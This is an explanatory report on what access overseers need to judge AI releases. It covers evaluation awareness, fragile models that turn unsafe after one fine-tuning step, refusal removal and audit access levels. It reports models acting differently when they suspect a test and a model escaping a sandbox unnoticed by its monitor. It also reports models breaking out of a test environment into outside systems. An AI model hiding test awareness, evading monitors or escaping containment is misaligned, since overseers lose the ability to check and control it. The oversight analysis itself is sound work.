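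Anthropic used the model's internals to look for test awareness in Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the method from Anthropic's system card, the document it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

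Anthropic had already written in the system card for Mythos 5 that its models' awareness of tests was "not always verbalized". An overseer who looked for suspicion only in the model's written reasoning would therefore undercount it. But nobody can check either the 43% or the NLA descriptions against the truth.

AISI tested a pre-release version too, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two percentages come from different tests and measure different things. Anthropic's measure leaves out cases where the model considers that it might be in a test but acts as it would have anyway.

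If the overseer drops every test in which the model seemed to suspect it was being tested, as the evaluators of the Beam model did, she loses most of her evidence. At a suspicion rate of 96%, she would have 40 tests left out of 1,000. If the model behaved well in all 1,000 and she could count them all, she could be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. With 40, she could rule out only rates above about 7%. The 40 may also be unrepresentative, since whatever made them seem real could affect the model's behaviour in other ways. Internal readings would help her choose which tests to drop, but they can't replace the dropped tests.

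She would lose less evidence if she knew how much the model's suspicion of being tested changes its behaviour. If it changes nothing, she can keep all 1,000 tests. cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. A score of 6 shows that awareness of the test shaped some choice, but that choice could be to avoid cheating, to cheat because nothing seemed real, or merely to mention the test. As in the audit for gender bias, researchers with white-box access could remove the signal for test awareness from the activations and see whether the model behaves differently, though they would have to check that the change doesn't disturb anything else.

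Anthropic's case for release rests on more than tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August for earlier models, argues that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from "context-dependent misalignment", which resembles Srivastava's rare triggers, is low. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the model did misbehave. The report lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

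If tests can't rule out rare bad behaviour, the overseer has to rely more on catching it once the model is in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives details of a test in which AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the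 most complicated actions.

Reading the model's reasoning as well would help, but written reasoning may be becoming less informative. 凤凰网科技 also reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When a model can do more without writing anything down, a text monitor misses more of how it reached its decision, so seeing the internals becomes more valuable.

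Evidence from internals may not have changed the verdict on Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the risk from misalignment "remains 'low'" and tentatively agrees. The rating stayed the same while the internal measure of test awareness rose from 35% to 43%. In the system card for the earlier 5.1 models, Anthropic attributed its "increased uncertainty" to behaviour, specifically incidents discovered in cybersecurity evaluations.

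Although the internal readings didn't change the verdict, they had value for this decision if some possible reading, such as signs of a hidden plan, would have led Anthropic to hold the model back. Outsiders could tell whether that was so if Anthropic stated in advance which readings would stop a release. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's risk categories work this way, and writes that borderline assessments are still "ultimately" a matter of "vibes".

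## Allowing a model to be fine-tuned or its weights to be released

The release decisions so far concerned frozen models, whose weights stay the same once people start using them. An overseer who knew a frozen model's answer to every possible input, and how often users would send each one, would not need to see its internals. Rare triggers make this knowledge very hard to get.

Companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, developers publish weights for anyone to download and modify, and an overseer who finds a flaw may send the model back for retraining. In each case, the overseer has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that even complete knowledge of a model's current answers is not enough to judge what it will become.

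### Two models with the same answers

Training changes a model's weights in steps. At each step, software measures the model's error on some examples (the loss), works out how the loss would change with each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. The step size sets how far they move.

Bakman and colleagues call a model aligned if it gives no answer on a list of forbidden answers, and robust to an update if it is still aligned after one step of that update. They prove that an aligned model need not be robust, and that no black-box method can certify robustness, even with unlimited queries. Under mild conditions, this holds for any list of forbidden answers and any set of update examples, including harmless examples unrelated to the forbidden answers.

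The proof rescales two layers of the model so that their product stays the same but their gradients change. In the simplest version, a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. One model has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return their input unchanged, so an overseer cannot tell them apart by querying them.

We now update both models on the input 1, with a step size of 0.1 and a loss that rises by 1 for each unit of output. The gradient for each factor is the other factor, because changing one factor by one unit changes the output by the value of the other.

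| | Factors before | Output before | Factors after | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Second model | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.99 and −0.9 | −8.99 |

The second model's small factor moves by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is ten times its own size. In general, with step size η and loss gradient g, the output after the step is

w₁w₂ − ηg(w₁² + w₂²) + η²g²w₁w₂.

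Queries reveal the product w₁w₂ but not the sum of squares. If the product is 1, the sum of squares can be any number 2 or higher, so the output after this step can be any number 0.81 or lower.

In a neural network, the two factors are matrices W₁ and W₂. For any invertible matrix A, replacing them with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂A leaves every answer unchanged. Bakman and colleagues show that, for some A, the updated model gives a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen input. Among other conditions, the model must not already fit the update examples perfectly, since the gradient would then be zero. The written proof covers a model that outputs a single number and an update to only its last two layers.

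The complete list of a model's answers is a garbling of its weights, meaning that it can be derived from the weights but may omit information they contain. The list includes everything an overseer needs to decide whether to deploy the model with its weights frozen. It may not be enough for her to decide whether to permit updates, because two models can have identical lists even when she should allow updates to one and refuse them for the other.

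Anyone who sees the factors 10 and 0.1 can spot the imbalance and, if allowed to change them, can replace both with 1 without changing the model's answers. Reducing the step size to 0.001 also helps in this example, since the second model's output then falls only to 0.90. But the theorem holds for every step size, because someone who knows the step size in advance can choose more extreme factors.

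### Language models that change after one step

To see whether language models can behave like this, Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They then trained each version for a single step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They tested jailbreak safety (three sets of mostly harmful requests), honesty (two sets of general-knowledge questions) and privacy (facts about fictitious authors that the model should not reveal).

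| | Llama before | Llama after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answers, AdvBench | 4.6% | 91.5% | 5.2% | 95.6% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmfulQA | 5.3% | 57.3% | 2.5% | 54.0% |
| Unsafe answers, Aegis 2.0 | 7.1% | 45.7% | 4.6% | 45.8% |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 45.1% | 93.8% | 38.6% | 87.4% |
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 53.1% | 86.6% | 61.5% | 81.0% |
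| Private facts revealed | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Before the update, the fragile versions did about as well as the original models. The fragile Mistral gave fewer unsafe answers on AdvBench than the original. The same update changed the original Llama's scores by less than one percentage point and the original Mistral's by less than five.

The effect depended on the examples used for the update. After a step on Dolly, another collection of instructions, the fragile versions gave unsafe answers to 78% (Llama) and 92% (Mistral) of AdvBench requests. After a step on mathematics problems, the figures were 8% and 15%. But when Bakman and colleagues built and tested fragile versions with a step ten times as large, the mathematics problems also led to unsafe answers. Even after 200 steps on Alpaca, the fragile Llama gave unsafe answers to 81% of AdvBench requests.

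Unlike the pairs in the proof, these pairs of models do not behave identically, so a large enough set of queries might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can make it pass any fixed benchmark.

A second theorem shows that, again under mild conditions, one rescaling can make a single step bring out every forbidden answer on a list, provided the hidden layer has more units than the list has answers. The amount of hidden misbehaviour can therefore grow in proportion to the layer's width. To test this, Bakman and colleagues counted how many random sequences of text they could hide in a model so that one step would reveal them. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The number of sequences grew roughly in proportion to the size of the add-on. All the runs used the same Llama model,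 so they don't show that larger language models can hide more than smaller ones.

### Trying the update

An ideal overseer who has the weights, the update examples and the training settings can calculate the updated model exactly. For one step, she needs only the current weights and their gradients on those examples. Over many steps, predictions based on the first gradients can be wrong. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) shows that early updates may avoid the directions that matter for safety, while the curvature of the loss steers later updates towards them. Under the paper's conditions, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large.

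The simpler approach is to update a copy of the model and test the result. The overseer must be able to modify the model, but she doesn't have to understand it. She doesn't have to see the weights either, because a developer can give her an interface that accepts training examples and lets her query the tuned model. An auditor who is allowed to read every activation but not to change the model can't run this test. Someone with a copy of the weights can both read the activations and run the test.

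A trial update helps only if it resembles the updates that will follow. If fragile and robust models give identical answers, no number of queries will help the overseer tell them apart. With the last section's payoffs and its 5% probability of a bad model, a trial update that exposes every fragile model is worth 5, the same as certainty was worth in that section. A single small step on mathematics problems would have been worth almost nothing for detecting the fragile Llama, which still passed its tests afterwards.

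Trial updates can also be useful for a model that will stay frozen. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues studied 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that had been through training to remove dangerous biological knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of it as the best of five prompt-only attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret on 60 of the 65. So fine-tuning usually gives a cautiously high estimate of what an inventive user might get out of a model with prompts alone.

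### Do ordinary models behave like this?

Bakman and colleagues leave open whether such extreme fragility arises unintentionally. The single step left their original models almost unchanged. But ordinary models can lose much of their safety training over a few dozen steps.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two models on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, which took 25 steps. The share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers rose from 6% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. When they used LoRA instead, the share was below 5% for both models. After LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, it was 45% for Llama and 9% for Qwen.

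Each model also received extra safety training, on either 256 examples or about 10,000. Both versions then gave no unsafe answers. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the version with 256 safety examples was less safe than the version with about 10,000 in all four combinations of model and dataset. It was also less safe than the model with no extra safety training, which had scored worse before the fine-tuning. An overseer who chose between these two by their earlier test results would have picked the one that became less safe. Because nobody had built these models to be fragile, this is better evidence about everyday decisions than the worst-case construction.

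The size of the effect depends heavily on how people train the model. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 16% of the time, but only about 5% with better settings, such as step size and the number of examples per step. Fine-tuning on another dataset, ORCA, did almost no harm. Guo, Chen and colleagues used a step size at the top of the range that Kim and colleagues tried on that model, and Llama-3.1's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 69% to 55%, which suggests poor settings. The two studies also counted unsafe answers differently, with Kim and colleagues looking for refusal phrases and Guo, Chen and colleagues having a language model judge each answer.

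The kind of task also matters. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that safety fell after fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment and code data, while *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers preserved the safeguards. Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Guo, Chen and colleagues say they don't know whether it applies to the largest models.

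### Offering fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers keeps the weights, so it can choose the training settings and test every tuned model before anyone uses it. It can therefore permit the update without knowing how it will turn out, and decide afterward whether to serve the result. The tuned model is frozen by then, so the company can make this second decision from the model's answers alone, though testing may miss a problem if a customer has trained the model to misbehave only on rare inputs.

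Checking the customer's data can't replace this second test. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters catch openly harmful examples but can miss harmless-looking ones that weaken a model's safeguards.

If fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the company may be able to restore them with little additional training. Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example update, and 50 after the 5,000-example one. Starting each answer with a fixed apology also restored many of the refusals, without any training. They conclude that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's ability to recognize harmful requests mostly intact but disrupts the step from recognition to refusal.

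### Publishing the weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, control how other people train them or test the resulting versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends judging the whole range of versions that others could make. It treats worst-case fine-tuning as a necessary test before release and recommends giving auditors full access to weights and internal states. A fine-tuning interface is too limited for these auditors, because attackers will also be able to edit activations and delete parts of the model.

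An overseer should expect determined users to remove a published model's refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. For every model, the most effective modification raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score on a test of general ability fell by no more than a tenth. Another test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, or of whether its refusals survive modification, would therefore rarely change the overseer's decision, so she needs to know what the model can do without refusals.

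OpenAI ran such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to stop refusing and to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming that an attacker might spend millions of dollars on computing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it always refused, while the modified one did better than human experts. In cybersecurity, where the model had never refused the tests, the extra training made little difference. In OpenAI's own tests, the modified models generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged below its "High" risk level. These results contributed to the decision to publish.

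Comparing gpt-oss with o3 and other open models requires information about those models, which no amount of access to gpt-oss could have supplied. The result also depends on when the comparison is made. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could still reach a dangerous level. Their test gives only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, because later training methods may get more capability out of the same weights.

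Knowing how the developer trained the model can also help. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the original training data one of the most durable defences, because fine-tuning can't restore knowledge the model never had. This filtering doesn't stop a user from supplying that knowledge in a prompt. The gpt-oss results are less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, with no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

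Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so later evidence can't change the decision, but a developer can gather evidence in stages beforehand. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Retraining to repair a flaw

Retraining is another update and produces another model to judge, although the worked example with three kinds of model treated it as a safe option with a payoff of 0. Tests of the old model don't show whether the repair worked or what else it changed. If the overseer will keep the repaired model frozen, she can test its answers, as with any tuned model. If others will update it later, she also has to know whether the repair removed the flaw or only suppressed it.

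Attempts to remove biological knowledge show how different the results of prompting a model and modifying it can be. Llama-3-8B answered 70% of the test questions correctly before removal and 26% after the most successful method, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, so an overseer limited to queries would have thought the removal had worked very well. When Che and colleagues modified the model, its score went back up to 66%. A single step of fine-tuning recovered more than 25 percentage points against six of the eight removal methods. The one method that mostly withstood fine-tuning impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

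Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid the refusals that extra safety training had produced, and restored refusals may be just as fragile. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing such damage, leaves open whether its repairs survive repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Before an overseer lets anyone fine-tune a repaired model, she should therefore fine-tune a copy in a similar way and repeat the test that revealed the original flaw.

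## How audit proposals and the EU code match access to decisions

Overseers usually have to negotiate access before knowing what they will find, so several groups have tried to set out in advance how much access each kind of decision requires. They build on the 2024 argument by Casper, Kolt and colleagues that nobody can audit a model rigorously with queries alone. The newer schemes reserve deeper access for the decisions that seem to need it.

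### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Each level covers access to the model, information about it, and time for testing.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to the model | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safety training, switches for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves |
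| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | How the developer ran its own tests, settings of the deployed product | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 working days | No extra time | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, or new models with low risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or when deployment depends on the result |

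They call AL2 grey-box access, although it includes fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues count as white-box. An AL2 evaluator can therefore run a trial update, as in the last section, without seeing the weights, but can't run a probe because activations are available only at AL3.

The last suggested use of AL3 raises the question of whether evaluations at the other two levels affect the decision to deploy. If that decision doesn't depend on an evaluation's result, the evaluation doesn't help with it, however deep the access. The evaluation may still inform someone else's decision. It may also give customers and governments more confidence, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate benefit, but a test that could not have stopped a release is a poor reason for confidence in that release.

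The size of an update is also an imperfect guide to how much access an evaluator needs, since even a little fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training. AL1 is enough to notice such a change, as long as the evaluator repeats the safety tests on the updated model.

### Four assurance levels

A broader scheme, also from January 2026, grades audits of whole companies. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions, which depends largely on how much deception by the company they could detect.

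| Level | Access and duration | What the audit should detect | What it can still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents; weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safeguards | Capabilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, safety documents, staff interviews; months | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud |
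| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, internal communications; several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Inspection of weights, hardware and facilities; continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

The scheme recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. According to the scheme, only AAL-1 was achievable at the time of writing, with AAL-2 expected to be ready by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest.

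The access levels mainly determine how much an evaluator can see, while the assurance levels also determine how far she can trust what she sees. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. If the company gives her a safer model than the one it deploys, her test's error rates are correct for the model she tested, not for the deployed one. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the model she tests is the same as the deployed one.

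The two schemes label access differently. AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words, as part of black-box access. Charnock and colleagues put the closely related word probabilities in AL2 and full access to logits in AL3. A reader told that an evaluator had "black-box access" therefore can't tell what she could do, and a list of permitted methods would be more useful.

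### When a higher level is better

Charnock and colleagues specify three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below. The levels therefore form a chain in the Blackwell order, meaning that a higher level is at least as good as a lower one for every decision. This guarantee assumes an ideal evaluator, but the auditors in AuditBench did worse with some additional tools than with chat alone.

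But Charnock and colleagues also let developers choose a different level for each aspect of access, so offers can't always be ranked from less access to more. Suppose one developer offers an evaluator three working weeks of queries and another offers three days with the weights. The behaviour she fears occurs on 1 in 10,000 test inputs, and she can run and check 1,000 inputs a day. She has a 78% chance of seeing it at least once in three weeks, but only 26% in three days. If the model will stay frozen and access to its internals doesn't help her find the behaviour faster, three weeks of queries are better. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, three days with the weights may be better, because she can try out some updates, which no number of queries can replace.

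An evaluator with unlimited time would always prefer the weights, but limited time restricts which reports she can produce. More documents may also be of little use to her because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, someone with only a few days is unlikely to get through them.

They also argue that one aspect of access can't replace another. Their example is that backdoors are very hard to find with queries, even for someone who has all the training data. The experiment with secretly loyal models gives some reason to doubt this example, because checking the training data worked where queries had mostly failed. For that decision, a developer could have offered the data instead of the weights.

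### What deeper access costs

Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients may let someone reconstruct some of its weights. An evaluator who finds ways around a model's safeguards also creates a record that would help an attacker. Evaluators who work for several developers may carry what they learn at one to another. Developers also have to assign staff to supervise the evaluation and may have to delay the release. If they keep changing the model in the meantime, the evaluator's findings may not apply to the version they release.

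A calculation shows when deeper access is worth these drawbacks. As in the section on rare behaviour, suppose that releasing a good model gains 10, releasing a bad one loses 100 and withholding either gains 0. A shallow audit finds half of all bad models and a deep audit finds 80%, and neither flags a good one. The deep audit adds a loss of 0.6 from delay and 0.1 from staff time. It also has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak that would lose 100, which adds an expected loss of 0.5, for a total of 1.2.

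If the model has a 5% chance of being bad, the deep audit avoids an additional loss of 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5, which is more than its cost. At 1%, as might be true of a minor update, it avoids only 0.3 and isn't worth the cost. The deep audit is worth its cost when the probability of a bad model is between 4% and about 29%. Below that range, a bad model is too unlikely to justify the audit. Above about 17%, the overseer would withhold the model even after a clean shallow audit, so the deep audit is useful because a clean result lets her release it. Above about 29%, this benefit is smaller than the audit's cost, and above 33% she would withhold the model even after a clean deep audit.

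The stakes matter as much as the probability. If a bad release caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the deep audit would be worth 3 even at a 1% probability. A scheme that bases access only on the size of the capability jump would allow too little access to this model.

A developer bears the delay, the staff time and most of the risk of leaks from an audit, but other people bear much of the harm from a bad model. Suppose the developer would suffer only a fifth of that harm. If the probability of a bad model is 5%, the deep audit is worth 0.3 to the developer and costs it 1.2, so the developer would refuse an audit whose total benefits exceed its total costs. This is a reason to let someone other than the developer set the level of access.

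### Getting one answer without the weights

Developers can reduce the risk of leaks while still giving evaluators most of the information. The simplest method is an interface that lets evaluators fine-tune a model or read its activations while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 today by using these interfaces and ordinary precautions such as confidentiality agreements.

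Other methods aim to reveal only the answer to an agreed question. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs a program so that even the machine's owner can't look inside. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads her tests, and both see only the output they agreed on. A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a computation on hidden data gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about the data.

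In theory, this is all an overseer needs. An overseer choosing among three actions never needs a report with more than three possible messages, so the weights can stay secret if someone can compute the right message from them. In the calculation above, removing the risk of leaks would cut the cost of the deep audit from 1.2 to 0.7, making the audit worth running at probabilities of about 2.3% or higher.

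Evaluators already get some yes-or-no answers, but they have to take them on trust. For example, OpenAI assured METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A proof or an enclave could let METR check such an assurance.

Someone still has to choose the question in advance. An enclave could return the score of an agreed probe, but it would help less when the evaluator has to explore the model to find out what to ask. Thousands of answers may together reveal much of what the developer wanted to hide. A proof shows only that the developer ran the stated test on some set of weights, not that the test is a good one. The developer needs a further proof to show that customers get answers from the same weights.

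The technology isn't ready for routine use on the largest models either. Charnock and colleagues write that these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. By January 2026, OpenMined had tried its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), using enclaves on Nvidia H100 chips, but only on small, non-production systems.

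### What the EU code requires

The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models has a chapter on the most capable ones. This chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers who sign to test such models themselves and have independent outside evaluators test them too. Developers must give the evaluators adequate access, including "as appropriate" activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also provide relevant training data and enough time, at least 20 working days for most risks. During the drafting, one lobbying submission asked for more flexible methods instead of an emphasis on grey-box and white-box access. The final text keeps activations and gradients, but "as appropriate" can be interpreted broadly.

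The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk. This is close to the idea of a report that is sufficient for a decision, because it makes the right amount of access depend on the purpose. But the definition also lists best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods as three ways to meet it. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

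Those three standards describe how established a method is, not how much it reveals. The glossary defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If no developer gives outsiders more than query access, that access can count as best practice even for decisions it can't support. Charnock and colleagues warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, isn't necessarily enough to comply with the code.

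The code also allows exceptions. A developer who can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search may go ahead without one, but must take the added uncertainty into account. A model also needs no outside evaluation for a given risk if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, which means that its benchmark scores are no higher, the developer foresees no new way for it to cause harm, and no known differences would materially increase the risk. The weakness of this test is that it counts only known differences. Fine-tuned models that lost their refusals often became slightly less capable too, so a developer could not have detected the problem from their scores alone.

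Before release, the developer sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The report must describe the access that inside and outside evaluators had, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents the developer from choosing the most flattering examples. But if bad behaviour occurs in 10% of a test's transcripts, a random sample of five has a 59% chance of containing none of it. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must also include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

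Signatories to the EU code may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs from outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' permission. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass those tests.

### What EU law allows the regulator to see

The code covers only developers who sign it, but the AI Act is binding. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model and demand access to it "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Office can do this to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, or to check a developer's compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient. A compliance check therefore starts with documents, and the Office turns to the model only if they don't settle the question. This saves money in the same way as running a low-cost probe on every request and a more expensive check only on the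 doubtful ones.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also known as the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), goes into much more detail. Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include the weights, the computers that host the model, permission to inspect and modify the model's state while it is running, and anything else the developer's employees can access. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. These powers cover everything in AL3's list of access to the model. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

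The regulation also requires different amounts of evidence for different decisions. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if its developer appears at first sight to have infringed the rules. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A temporary ban is easier to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent, so it makes sense to impose one on weaker evidence.

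### What evaluators have received

Actual access has been uneven. Even the lowest access level includes 20 working days, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. No developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 working days, and nobody outside a developer had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Some developers had offered elements of AL2, such as fine-tuning or word probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. Much of this access falls between the levels and can't be ranked against them.

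These findings date from January 2026. Later that year, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In terms of model access, the published tests fit AL1.

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Office can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and it can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They can't study the internals of every major model, so they will have to choose which decisions justify the effort.

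The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026). Such requests are the step before an evaluation of compliance under Article 92. Developers of the most capable models had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce risk. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models.

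Some of the information a regulator needs isn't in the model. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office could not have learned of the incident from the models' weights.

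### Releasing a model nobody fully understands

Neither the code nor the AI Act's rules on evaluations require anyone to understand how a model works before it is released. Signatories of the code must define measurable levels of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They must add a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk but doesn't set a minimum level of explainability.

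There is a good case for this approach, because understanding a model is useful to an overseer only if it could improve her decision. If skilled testers remove a model's refusals, fine-tune it for biology and still can't get dangerous help from it, she can decide about that risk without knowing why they failed. Regulators likewise approve drugs based on trials, even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. And in AuditBench, the tools auditors used to read a model's internals were, on average, hardly better than ordinary conversation with the model.

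Safeguards outside the model can also reduce how much an overseer needs to know about it. In the earlier calculation, she would release a model without an audit only if its probability of being bad was below about 9%. If monitoring and the option to withdraw the model cut the loss from a bad release from 100 to 20, that threshold would rise to 33%. At a probability of 5%, even perfect knowledge of the model would then be worth only 1, less than the extra cost of the deep audit. But she has to know that the safeguards work, and AISI's monitor missed many of Mythos 5.2's escapes from the least protected sandbox.

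The case weakens as models become more capable. Once a model could cause serious harm, the overseer can no longer rely on its inability to do so and has to judge whether it will. Behavioural tests are less informative about this if the model recognises them, a problem that drug trials don't have. The code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it, and signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to reduce this risk in their tests.

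One of the methods the code suggests is fine-tuning, which requires deeper access than queries but no understanding of the internals. The same is true of a trial update, or of removing the signal for test awareness and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In each case, the evaluator changes something inside the model and judges the result by its outputs. A regulator can therefore base a release decision entirely on a model's behaviour and still have good reason to give evaluators access to its internals.
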